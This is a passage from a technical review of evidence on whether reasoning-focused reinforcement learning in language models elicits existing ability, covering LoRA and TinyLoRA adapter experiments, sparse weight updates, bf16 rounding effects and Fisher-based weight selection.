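Wang and colleagues suggest that LoRA quickly learns the format of reasoning without changing the model's knowledge. In most of their runs, the format reward and the length of the answers changed course at some point, while the accuracy reward did not. The best checkpoint tended to come just before that point. But if the best checkpoint is largely a matter of luck, its timing is weak evidence. The starting model had also already learned to write long reasoning through distillation from R1. Tina therefore shows that a small adapter can improve a model that already reasons, and whatever the adapter brought out may have come from the distillation rather than from pretraining.

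### Rank 1 against full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines avoided that complication by starting from a base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The team trained it by reinforcement learning on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tried a range of learning rates for each rank and for full fine-tuning. A rank-1 adapter matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning, within the noise of reinforcement learning.

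A second experiment used Qwen3-8B-Base and DeepMath, a larger and harder set of problems, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. When each method used its best learning rate, adapters and full fine-tuning had almost identical training curves and similar scores on AIME 2024 and 2025. With both methods, the answers grew longer and began to include backtracking and self-checking.

This is better evidence than Tina that reinforcement learning needs few trainable parameters, because each method had its own learning rate and no result depends on a checkpoint that scored well by chance. It doesn't settle whether the model already had the ability before training. The fully trained model could change all 8 billion weights and learned no more than the rank-1 adapter. Either the training taught neither model much, or what it taught fits into about 3 million parameters.

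SFT gave a different result. Thinking Machines trained adapters of rank 1 to 512 on instruction-following examples and on reasoning traces, and measured the loss, which is much less noisy than a test score. With full fine-tuning and high-rank adapters, the loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower-rank adapters followed the same line at first but then learned more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they slowed down. So an adapter can run out of capacity in SFT, which may be one reason adapters fall behind on very large sets of traces.

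The other possible reason is poor settings, and the study identified three that matter. The first is which matrices get an adapter. Each layer has attention matrices, which carry information between tokens, and MLP matrices, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. A rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices alone did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the MLP matrices alone, although both had about 250 million trainable parameters. Adding attention adapters to the MLP ones did not improve results further. The same held for reinforcement learning on MATH. Hu and colleagues had recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many later papers did so.

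The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, in both SFT and reinforcement learning, and a fit across 14 Llama and Qwen models put the ratio at 9.8. For runs of under about 100 steps, the ratio may be closer to 15. LoRA's best rate hardly depends on the rank r, because the product BA is a sum of r rank-1 pieces that all have the same expected first step, and dividing by r turns the sum into an average. Thinking Machines has no good explanation for the factor of ten, but it means that a comparison using the same learning rate for both methods puts at least one of them at a disadvantage.

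Batch size is the third setting. On 10,000 reasoning traces, larger batches hurt the adapters more than they hurt full fine-tuning, and raising the rank didn't help. This is probably because training a product of two matrices works less well than training one matrix directly. With batches of 32 examples, the gap between adapters and full fine-tuning was smaller and shrank as training went on.

A LoRA run also needs about two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning. For each N × N matrix, full fine-tuning does N² multiplications in the forward pass, N² to pass the error back and N² to compute the weight update. LoRA replaces the last of these with a step that needs far fewer multiplications.

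### How TinyLoRA works

Even at rank 1, an adapter's column and row are as long as the sides of the matrix. Morris and colleagues wanted to go lower, and their method, TinyLoRA, does so in four steps:

1. Singular value decomposition splits each frozen matrix W into directions ordered by strength. TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest, stored as U, Σ and V, and never changes them.
2. It inserts a 2 × 2 matrix R between them, so that W' = W + UΣRVᵀ. R controls how the two strongest input directions feed the two strongest output directions. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, stops here and trains the entries of R.
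3. TinyLoRA instead builds R from fixed random matrices P₁ … Pᵤ and trains only their weights in the mixture: R = v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ.
4. Several matrices can share the same trained numbers v₁ … vᵤ. If every matrix in the model shares them, the whole update has u trained numbers, and u can be 1.

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, or 196 in total. The 196-parameter version therefore has one trained number per matrix, and sharing each number across up to 16 matrices would give 13. Each number would then scale a fixed random change in up to 16 matrices at once. Training sets only these numbers, and everything else comes from pretraining and a random number generator. Keeping more than two directions per matrix made the results worse, which Morris and colleagues attribute to harder optimisation.

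In one set of experiments, they trained on the 7,500 problems of GSM8K, sampling four answers to each. In the other, they trained on 8,523 of the hardest problems from a larger maths collection, sampling eight answers to each, and tested the model on six benchmarks. For each update size, they tried seven learning rates and kept the best, averaged over three runs.

The table shows some of the results on the six benchmarks. Full fine-tuning raised the average from 32.7% to 48.0% for the first model, from 40.3% to 55.2% for the second, and from 37.2% to 59.5% for the third.

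| Model | Trained numbers | Average score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16 | 37.1 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 252 | 45.0 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 129,024 | 46.9 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 196 | 43.7 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 392 | 52.8 | 70% |
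| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 100,352 | 55.0 | 80% |

Morris and colleagues conclude that larger models need fewer trained parameters, and suggest that training a handful might be enough for models with a trillion parameters. This is expected if larger models already have more abilities that training can bring out.

The maths model doesn't fit this pattern. It is the same size as the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model and has had extra training on mathematical text, so it should have at least as much latent ability in maths. Yet training 196 numbers recovered only 29% of its gap, compared with 87% for the Instruct model.

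### Which model the starting scores belong to

A likely explanation is that the starting scores for the Instruct model belong to a different model. Morris and colleagues took both the starting and full fine-tuning scores from Zeng and colleagues' SimpleRL-Zoo study (2025), which applied reinforcement learning to base models. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) later reran TinyLoRA on ten models and tested both the base and the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows their scores for the models before training beside the two rows from Morris and colleagues.

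| Test | Morris and colleagues, before training | Kulkarni and colleagues, base | Kulkarni and colleagues, Instruct | Morris and colleagues, 13 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 88.0 | 91.7 | 91.8 |
| MATH500 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 75.4 | 74.6 |
| Minerva | 25.7 | 32.7 | 41.2 | 27.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 28.6 | 36.8 | 36.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 16.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 54.5 |
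| Average | 40.3 | 40.6 | 51.4 | 50.1 |

On every test except Minerva, the "before training" scores closely match the base model's, and the scores after training 13 numbers match the untrained Instruct model's about as closely. If Morris and colleagues trained the Instruct model, as their table states, most of the 66% is the difference between two published Qwen models, and training the 13 numbers may have added almost nothing. If they trained the base model and mislabelled it, the 66% figure is still valid.

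The two groups used different test software, so this comparison can't prove which happened. But the rerun favours the first reading, because when Kulkarni and colleagues trained 16 numbers in the base model, its MATH500 score rose only to 67.7%, well short of 74.6%. The first reading would also explain the odd result for the maths model, whose starting scores presumably do belong to it.

The separate GSM8K experiment has a similar problem. Training 13 parameters raised the score from 76% to 91%, and the figures imply that full fine-tuning reached about 96%, so the 13 parameters recovered about 75% of the gap. But Kulkarni and colleagues measured 91.7% for the untrained Instruct model when it always wrote its most likely token and 90.9% when it sampled at random. Compared with those scores, 91% is roughly no gain, and compared with the 88.2% in the table, it is a gain of only three points.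 If the 76% came from an unsuitable prompt or answer format, training mainly corrected the format. The table also gives 76% as the starting score of the 3-billion-parameter model, which may be a coincidence.

### The same 13 numbers trained with SFT

Morris and colleagues also trained their tiny adapters on GSM8K with SFT. With 13 parameters, SFT reached 83% and reinforcement learning 91%. With 120 parameters, SFT reached 84% and reinforcement learning 95%. SFT worked best with a million or more parameters. Their explanation is that SFT must fit every token of an answer, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right, while the reward in reinforcement learning depends only on what makes answers correct.

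The comparison changes both the training method and the source of the training text. The SFT runs used answers that the model hadn't written, whereas reinforcement learning always uses the model's own text. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

The result also depends on which starting score is used. SFT with 13 parameters gained seven points if the model started at 76%, but lost five if it started at 88.2% and nearly nine if it started at 91.7%. A loss would mean that the adapter had enough capacity to learn something, but that what it learned made the model worse. The loss would then reflect the training text rather than how much 13 parameters can hold.

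### The October 2026 rerun

Kulkarni and colleagues were mainly interested in training with Bayesian optimisation instead. When there are only a few numbers to set, one can try values, measure how many problems the language model solves and use a statistical model to choose the next values. They compared this method with GRPO in 2,098 runs on Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. In their version of TinyLoRA, all the matrices share the same 1 to 256 trained numbers.

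Each model was tested in two ways. In sampled testing, the model picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigns, as it does during reinforcement learning. In greedy testing, it always picks the most likely token. The table shows the accuracy of the Qwen2.5-7B base model after GRPO.

| Trained numbers | MATH500, sampled | MATH500, greedy | GSM8K, sampled | GSM8K, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
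| 0 | 43.5 | 64.0 | 64.9 | 88.0 |
| 4 | 50.4 | 64.8 | 71.8 | 86.7 |
| 16 | 57.8 | 67.7 | 77.6 | 88.5 |
| 256 | 60.4 | 67.1 | 80.5 | 88.2 |

Training greatly raised sampled accuracy but barely raised greedy accuracy. Even with 256 trained parameters, the model's sampled answers were correct less often than the untrained model's greedy answers. The simplest explanation is that the base model's most likely answers were already good, and training made the model sample them more often. This is good evidence for elicitation, and it comes from comparing sampled and greedy accuracy, not from the size of the update.

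An ordinary rank-32 LoRA adapter with 81 million parameters raised sampled accuracy on MATH500 by 28.5 points to 72.0%, which is above the untrained model's greedy score. TinyLoRA recovered 24% of that gain with 4 parameters, 50% with 16 and 59% with 256. Very small updates therefore recovered much of the gain, but the rest required far more than a few hundred parameters, at least with these settings.

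Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B provides the clearest example of an update suppressing an existing fault. Bayesian optimisation of two parameters raised its greedy accuracy on GSM8K from 41.5% to 68.8%, though results varied widely between runs. Part of the improvement came from stopping the model from repeating itself until it reached the length limit, which had spoiled a large share of the untrained model's answers. GRPO, which learns from sampled answers rather than the greedy ones affected by this repetition, gained only three points with the same two parameters.

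The Instruct models had little left to gain. With up to four numbers, GRPO changed their sampled accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500 by at most 1.2 points, and even an ordinary LoRA adapter added only 2.9 points on MATH500 to the 7-billion-parameter version. (Kulkarni and colleagues trained their larger models on MATH problems alone, so the GSM8K results don't exactly repeat the experiment of Morris and colleagues.)

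### Qwen, Llama and contaminated tests

Nearly all the large gains from tiny updates come from Qwen models. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models need about ten times as many trained numbers to reach the same score. Llama barely improved on GSM8K with fewer than five trained numbers and needed about 500 to reach 85%. Among 3-billion-parameter models with 100 trained numbers, Qwen averaged 74% and Llama 60%. In the rerun, training up to four numbers raised the sampled accuracy of the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models by at most 1.9 points.

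One worrying explanation is that Qwen saw the test problems in pretraining. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility and cite Wu and colleagues (2025), whose *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results in reinforcement learning to contaminated data. If a model has memorised the answers to a test, a tiny update could raise its score by making it recall them more reliably. The ability it had before fine-tuning would then be memory of those problems, not reasoning, and the gain would probably vanish on new ones. To show that reasoning was latent, studies therefore need problems written after the model's training data was collected.

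Besides contamination, Qwen's maths-heavy pretraining could explain its gains, by giving it real skill that is easy to bring out. But such pretraining isn't enough by itself. DeepSeek-Math-7B also had further pretraining on mathematical text, yet in the rerun its sampled accuracy on MATH500 fell 0.8 points after GRPO trained four numbers and rose 2.2 points after GRPO trained 16. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose 8.5 and 14.0 points. Something more specific to Qwen seems to matter, perhaps leaked test problems, worked solutions in the pretraining data or the structure of its weights.

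The other model families may also have had too little to learn from. Before training, the Llama base model answered 5.4% of MATH500 samples correctly. At that rate, at least 80% of the groups of four answers that GRPO compares would contain no correct answer and so give no reward signal. The actual share was probably higher, because the training set left out the easiest problems. A failure to improve under these conditions is weak evidence about how many trainable parameters Llama needs. Thinking Machines sampled 32 answers per problem on MATH and successfully trained the same Llama base model with a rank-1 adapter. This result is the best evidence that success with low-rank updates isn't limited to Qwen, but the adapter was more than 200,000 times as large as the 13-parameter one.

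### Other adapter designs

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared more than 12 kinds of adapter in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* and reached a less favourable view of very small ones. Most of their published scores are for the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model that Tina used. They trained it on 17,400 maths problems with a variant of GRPO and tested it on six maths benchmarks. On the smallest benchmarks they sampled 32 answers per problem, which gives much steadier scores than sampling one.

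The reported average scores don't match the mean of the six test scores printed beside them, so the table gives both. DoRA is a version of LoRA that separately trains the length and direction of each column of the weight matrix. VeRA freezes two random matrices and trains only the numbers that scale them. PiSSA starts the adapter from the strongest singular directions of the original matrix.

| Method | Reported average | Mean of the six tests |
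|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| DoRA | 46.6 | 40.6 |
| VeRA | 40.7 | 34.9 |
| PiSSA | 0.2 | 0.1 |

LoRA recovered 45% of the gap according to the reported averages, but none of it according to the mean of the six tests. DoRA beat full fine-tuning on both measures, and VeRA's gains were negligible. Yin and colleagues conclude that adapters below a minimum size can't support learning complex reasoning, and that rank-1 adapters are also too small.

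These results also make Tina's gain look smaller. The starting model scored 32.4% on AIME 2024 when averaged over 32 answers per problem, while Wang and colleagues had measured 23.3% from single answers. Tina's best AIME score is 11 points above the higher baseline, rather than 20 above the lower one, and neither gain is adjusted for choosing the best checkpoint.

The conclusion about a minimum size is hard to reconcile with the rank-1 results of Thinking Machines, but the experiments differ in ways that could matter. The main comparison used one learning rate for every method, including full fine-tuning, although the best rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning differ by a factor of ten. The starting model was also small and had already learned to reason, so even full fine-tuning added only two to four points. With gains this small, an adapter that adds nothing may lack capacity, or it may have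 been trained at the wrong learning rate.

Yin and colleagues think PiSSA collapsed because reinforcement learning works mainly outside a matrix's strongest directions, so an adapter built on those directions works against it. However, TinyLoRA acts only on the two strongest directions, and it raised sampled accuracy on the Qwen base models without collapsing. MiLoRA, which starts from the weakest directions, also did badly, with a reported average of 18.0%. Perhaps PiSSA and MiLoRA did badly because they were unstable at that learning rate, rather than because of the directions they used.

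A larger adapter can also fail where a smaller one works. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained LoRA adapters of increasing rank with GRPO. Performance was stable at low ranks, then broke down abruptly as the rank rose. In the adapters that failed, most of the update was concentrated in relatively few directions, despite the higher rank. DoRA and another structured method stayed stable over a wider range of settings and were competitive with full fine-tuning while training less than 0.6% of the parameters. Lack of capacity can't explain the LoRA failures, since they appeared as capacity increased. A poor score from an adapter therefore doesn't by itself show that the task needed a bigger update.

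## Comparing stored weights before and after training

An adapter limits the update before training starts, so to see what training does without that limit, researchers fine-tune every weight and measure the change. In May 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues measured the changes in checkpoints that other groups had published and found that reinforcement learning had left most of the stored weights unchanged. They concluded that it trains a small subnetwork inside the model. If so, pretraining may have prepared the part that reasoning training adjusts, which would support the view that the model already had the ability to reason. Later studies also found that reinforcement learning changes far fewer stored weights than SFT does, but they traced much of the effect to rounding.

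### Which models had sparse updates

Mukherjee and colleagues report that 68.5% to 96.0% of weights were unchanged across ten models. Only four of these models learned from answers they sampled during training, and in those four, 68.5% to 86.0% of the weights were unchanged. The 86.0% figure is for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, after about 8,000 steps of GRPO. The other six had preference training, which uses answers marked as better or worse to make the better ones more likely. The 96.0% figure comes from one of these six, so it isn't a result about learning to reason from a checker's rewards. Another preference-trained model, listed only in the appendix, had 53.2% of its weights unchanged, below the reported range.

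SFT had the opposite effect. In three pairs of checkpoints, only 6% to 15% of the weights stayed the same.

A sparse update can still change many weights. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has 671 billion weights, the 14% that changed comes to about 94 billion. The changes were spread throughout the model, with a similar share of entries changed in nearly every matrix. Only the layer normalisation weights, which rescale the signal inside each layer, hardly changed.

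This spread helps explain how a sparse update can have over 99% of the maximum rank. If 20% of the entries in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix change, each row has about 800 scattered changes, and such rows are almost never exact linear combinations of one another. Rounding also raises the rank. If training produced an exact rank-1 update, rounding each entry separately would add small errors in thousands of other directions. Near-full rank is therefore weak evidence that training needed all those directions, and such an update may keep much of its effect when reduced to rank 1.

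### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. One run used PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps. In that run, the restricted version scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% for full fine-tuning. The difference is 12 problems out of 500, less than one standard error, so the two versions did about equally well.

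The paper also reports that the two versions ended up with nearly the same weights. In the PRIME experiment, 90.5% of the weights agreed to within 0.00001, and all of them agreed to within 0.0001. But much of this agreement follows from the design, because neither version changed the frozen weights. If the run was as sparse as the released PRIME model, 77% of the weights had to match, and only about 59% of the rest agreed to within 0.00001. The looser tolerance is also a weak test. At the learning rate used, 0.0000005, a weight has to move in one direction for about 200 steps to change by 0.0001, so the untrained model might also have many weights within 0.0001 of the trained ones.

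The experiment shows that changing those weights was enough. To show that they were special, it would also have to show that changing the same number of randomly chosen weights was not enough.

Comparing separate runs gives better evidence for a special subnetwork. When two runs differed only in their random seed, 60.5% of the weights that one run changed also changed in the other, against 36.7% expected by chance. When the data, seed and algorithm all differed, the overlap was 59.1% of one run's changed weights (23.0% by chance) and 33.2% of the other's (12.9% by chance). Something about the starting model therefore affects which stored weights change.

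### Training on the model's own text

To find the cause, Mukherjee and colleagues compared models trained on text close to what the model itself would generate with models trained on text from other sources.

| Training | Text close to the model's own? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | Yes | 91.2% |
| The same, over repeated rounds of sampling | Yes | 69.4% |
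| Preference training after SFT on similar text | Yes | 81.4% |
| SFT on other text | No | 6.8% |
| Preference training without that SFT | No | 7.7% |

SFT can therefore produce sparse updates, and preference training can produce dense ones. The usual methods for keeping a model close to its starting point made little difference to sparsity. GRPO left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and 68.8% without one.

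The control is weakened by relying partly on published models that differ in more than their training text. One model in the original list also fits the explanation badly. Its developers applied preference training directly to the base version of Mistral-7B, using answers that model had not written, yet 76.9% of its weights were unchanged.

In a later study, *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that updates from on-policy distillation were sparse too, even though its token-by-token feedback is much richer than one reward per answer. So the small amount of information in a reward can't be the only reason for sparse updates.

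### How bf16 hides small changes

The stored weights are coarsely rounded. bf16 has only 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values from 0.5 to 1 is 0.5/128, or about 0.004. Storage rounds to the nearest value, so a weight in this range has to change by about 0.002 before its stored value changes. Near 0.01, the gap is much smaller and a change of about 0.00003 is enough.

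These thresholds are large compared with the steps used in reinforcement learning. Adam, the usual optimiser, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and a typical learning rate is 0.000001. The table shows how many steps of this size, all in the same direction, it takes to change the stored value.

| Starting weight | Gap between stored values | Change needed | Steps of 0.000001 |
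|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0039 | 0.0020 | 1,954 |
| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 0.000031 | 31 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 0.0000038 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000048 | 0.00000024 | 1 |

Most training systems keep a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, which accumulates small update steps until the bf16 value changes. If the only copy is in bf16, any step too small to change the stored value is lost, and the weight may never move. According to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), this is why direct bf16 training needs larger learning rates.

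The fixed tolerance of 0.00001 can also hide changes to small weights. Below about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a weight can change and still count as unchanged. For example, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 moves past more than 100 bf16 values, but the difference is only a tenth of the tolerance. When both checkpoints are in bf16, this error can only make an update look sparser than it is.

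Mukherjee and colleagues report in an appendix that, with a tolerance of 0.00000001, the figure of 96.0% falls to 71.8%, and the figure for a maths model trained by reinforcement learning falls from 80.8% to 52.5%. The figure for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter maths model falls only from 68.5% to 68.1%. The four largest drops, of 24 to 30 percentage points, are all in models built on Mistral-7B, perhaps because it has more tiny weights.

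*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one. It counts a weight as unchanged only if its values before and after training differ by no more than 0.1% of the larger. Two different bf16 values always differ by more than 0.39%, so only identical values count as unchanged. The table shows some of the paper's results.

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
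|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | SFT on DeepSeek-R1 output | 2.8% |
| The resulting model | RLVR, five separate runs | 36.3% to 53.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT on maths and code | 0.6% |
| The resulting model | GRPO on maths and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT on maths | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO on maths | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO on maths | 91.7% |

Across all the models, RLVR left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. The Qwen3-14B runs make the best comparison because both started from the same base model and reached similar maths scores. The difference between the two kinds of training is therefore real. But the lowest RLVR figures come from a model trained for more than 3,000 steps on a broad mix of tasks, in which most of the stored weights changed.

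### Absorbed updates

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (February 2026), Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO and recorded the gradients, which the optimiser uses to determine which way to move each weight. About 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient at every step, yet about 99% of the bf16 values were the same after the step as before it. Gradients therefore reach nearly all the weights outside the subnetwork, which Mukherjee and colleagues describe as untouched by training.

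They call this update absorption. A step has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change the stored value. At their learning rate of 0.000003, that rules out an immediate change for any weight above about 0.00077, which covers 95% to 98% of the weights in these models. A weight of 0.01 would need about 13 steps in the same direction. (The 99% is for a single step. Over a whole run, many more weights cross a threshold, which is why Zhu and colleagues' figures are lower.)

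In each run, the learning rate rose from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps. The share of unchanged weights began near 100%, was lowest around step 20, then recovered as the optimiser settled and stayed near 99% for the rest of the run.

Two direct experiments also suggest that rounding causes the sparsity. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated the same training in a 32-bit format instead of bf16. The models performed identically, but none of the sparsity remained. The updates had full rank with every algorithm they tried, including SFT.

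Rounding alone doesn't explain why training on the model's own text gives sparser updates. One reason may be that reinforcement learning keeps changing direction. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. Steps in random directions mostly cancel, so the distance they cover grows only with the square root of their number. A weight of 0.01 that needs 31 steps in one direction to change its stored value would need about 900 random ones. Learning rates also tend to be lower in reinforcement learning, because larger ones make it unstable. Miahi and Belilovsky saw instability above about 0.000005.

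The same 2026 study found that the choice of optimiser has an even larger effect on how many stored weights change. Adam rescales the gradients so that every weight moves by a similar amount. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does not, so weights with small gradients barely move. After reinforcement learning on maths, Qwen3-8B averaged 69.5% on six tests with a version of Adam and 70.0% with SGD. The Adam run changed about 9% of the stored weights and the SGD run about 0.01%. Qwen3-8B could already reason well before this training, so the similar scores may be partly because neither run added much.

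Together with the 32-bit result, this seriously weakens any argument that a sparse update shows the model already had the ability. Equally effective training can change almost all of the stored weights or almost none, depending on the number format and the optimiser, and neither choice affects what the model could do beforehand. In coarser formats, the same training would probably change even fewer stored weights. Miahi and Belilovsky project that 99.85% of weights would stay the same at each step in a 4-bit format.

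A finished bf16 checkpoint is still a working model that differs from the original in only a small fraction of its stored weights. A training system can therefore send only the changed weights to the machines that generate answers. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Miahi and Belilovsky cut each transfer this way from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes and reconstructed the weights exactly.

### The three-gate theory

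Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes updates look sparse, but think the apparent sparsity also reveals a pattern in which weights change. Five RLVR runs from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In the layer they examined, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes also formed bands along whole rows or columns of the attention matrices. Zhu and colleagues explain this with three "gates", which limit the size of each update, steer it and hide part of it.

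**The KL anchor.** Reinforcement learning only makes the current model's own answers more or less likely, so a single step can't change its behaviour much. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If a step changes the output distribution by at most K, then for small steps the change to any weight matrix satisfies

‖ΔW‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

where μ is the lowest curvature among the directions in which the step moves, meaning how strongly the output responds to a change in the weights. For example, halving K shrinks the bound by about 29%.

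Shenfeld and colleagues provide the best evidence that training on a model's own answers keeps its behaviour close to the original. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions with four methods. Two used the model's own answers and two used answers from elsewhere, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. The methods that used the model's own answers reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence from the original model, whether or not they learned from wrong answers.

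In a study of forgetting, KL divergence was a much better predictor than the size of the weight update. In a small image-classification experiment, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. A small change in the weights is therefore an unreliable sign of a small change in behaviour.

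The KL result also supports elicitation more directly than sparsity does, since it concerns answers the model already had some chance of giving. But the formula limits only one step. Each step starts from the current model, so thousands of steps could lead to answers the original model would almost never have produced.

**Model geometry.** The KL bound doesn't determine where a step goes. Zhu and colleagues argue that the structure of the pretrained weights steers the step away from the strongest directions of each matrix and towards directions of low curvature. The KL bound is weakest in the low-curvature directions, where μ is small. In their checkpoints, RLVR barely rotated the strongest directions and left their strengths almost unchanged, while SFT altered both much more. RLVR also changed fewer "principal weights" than expected by chance. These are the largest entries of each matrix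 when it is rebuilt from its strongest directions alone.

Rounding could produce part of this pattern, because it hides changes to large weights more often than changes to small ones, and principal weights tend to be large. Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR changed small weights more often than chance. When they removed the small weights from the principal set, its overlap with the changed weights fell further, which would also be expected from rounding. Rounding may also explain some of the overlap between runs with different seeds, because the same small weights are easy to change in every run. Comparing principal weights with other weights of equal size, or repeating the experiment with 32-bit weights, would distinguish between the two explanations.

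Zhu and colleagues designed the rotation test to show that the geometry is the cause. In two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, they multiplied one attention matrix by a rotation and adjusted the next so that the effects cancelled. In one of those layers, they also reordered the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the layer. These changes altered individual weights but not the function the model computed. The researchers then trained the model and compared the positions of the weights that training changed with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others.

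This rules out position in the matrix alone as the explanation for which weights change. It is weaker evidence for the specific theory, because overlap would probably disappear under any explanation that depends on individual weights. After the rotation, a given position holds a mixture of many old weights, and after the reordering it may belong to a different head. Rotation also changes which weights are small, so overlap would probably disappear even if the explanation were that small weights change more easily.

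Zhu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with some of its weights frozen. The table shows average scores on four maths tests after 320 steps.

| Weights allowed to change | Share of weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 |

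Training only the principal weights gave the worst result, as the theory predicts. Training only the small weights came closest to full fine-tuning at this point. Rounding explains that result at least as well as the theory does, because the model computes its answers with bf16 weights, and rounding to bf16 often removes changes to large weights. After 500 steps, the "non-principal or small" group scored 58.4, ahead of the small weights at 57.8 and just below full fine-tuning at 58.6.

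The theory also predicts that PiSSA, the adapter that starts from a matrix's strongest directions, will train poorly. PiSSA collapsed in Yin and colleagues' comparison. Zhu and colleagues tried it at three learning rates and found no clear gain over ordinary LoRA. It often collapsed earlier at the higher rates, so the collapse depends at least partly on the learning rate.

**Precision**, meaning the rounding effect, has the strongest evidence of the three explanations. The learning-rate and 32-bit experiments each changed one setting and removed most or all of the sparsity. Zhu and colleagues add that rounding can't fully explain the sparsity, because their training system keeps 32-bit values for the optimiser, so small steps can add up. Something must still determine which weights move far enough to cross a rounding threshold.

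### Choosing the weights before training

A more recent study predicts which weights matter without looking at a finished run. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, use a quantity called the diagonal Fisher. For a weight i, it is

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log π(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

taken over answers y that the model itself writes. It measures how much a small change to the weight would alter the probabilities of the model's own answers, and calculating it requires no rewards. They prove that the average gradient for a weight can be no larger than √Fᵢ times a factor that depends on the training signal. If Fᵢ is close to zero and that factor is moderate, the gradient must be small. This is compatible with Miahi and Belilovsky's finding that nearly every gradient is nonzero, since most of them can be tiny. It may also help explain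 why SGD changes so few weights.

Zhang and colleagues ranked the weights of Qwen3-1.7B-Base by Fisher value, froze all but the highest-ranked, and trained the rest by reinforcement learning. The model scored 22.65% on MATH500 before training. Training 0.1% of the weights closed 85% of the gap between that score and the score from training all of them, and training 5% closed 99%. Training random selections of the same size did substantially worse.

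This is better evidence than the original retraining experiment that a small set of weights can be enough, because the weights were selected before training and compared with a random control. It also shows that the starting model helps determine which weights are useful. But 0.1% of this model is about 1.7 million weights, similar in scale to a rank-1 adapter. Changing weights that strongly affect the model's answers could also be an effective way either to bring out an existing ability or to add a new one.

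### Full SFT on reasoning traces

The "small subnetwork" finding does not apply to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on long reasoning traces, the other main way of training models to reason. In Zhu and colleagues' table, most of the stored weights changed in models trained this way. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Tina's starting model, SFT left only 2.8% of the weights unchanged.

A dense update is no better evidence that SFT taught the model something new. Li and colleagues' adapters recovered most of the gain from full SFT, so full fine-tuning may change nearly every weight even when a much more restricted update would be enough. Sparse updates may still combine poorly, because runs from the same starting model often change the same weights.

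## Cutting a finished update down to one direction

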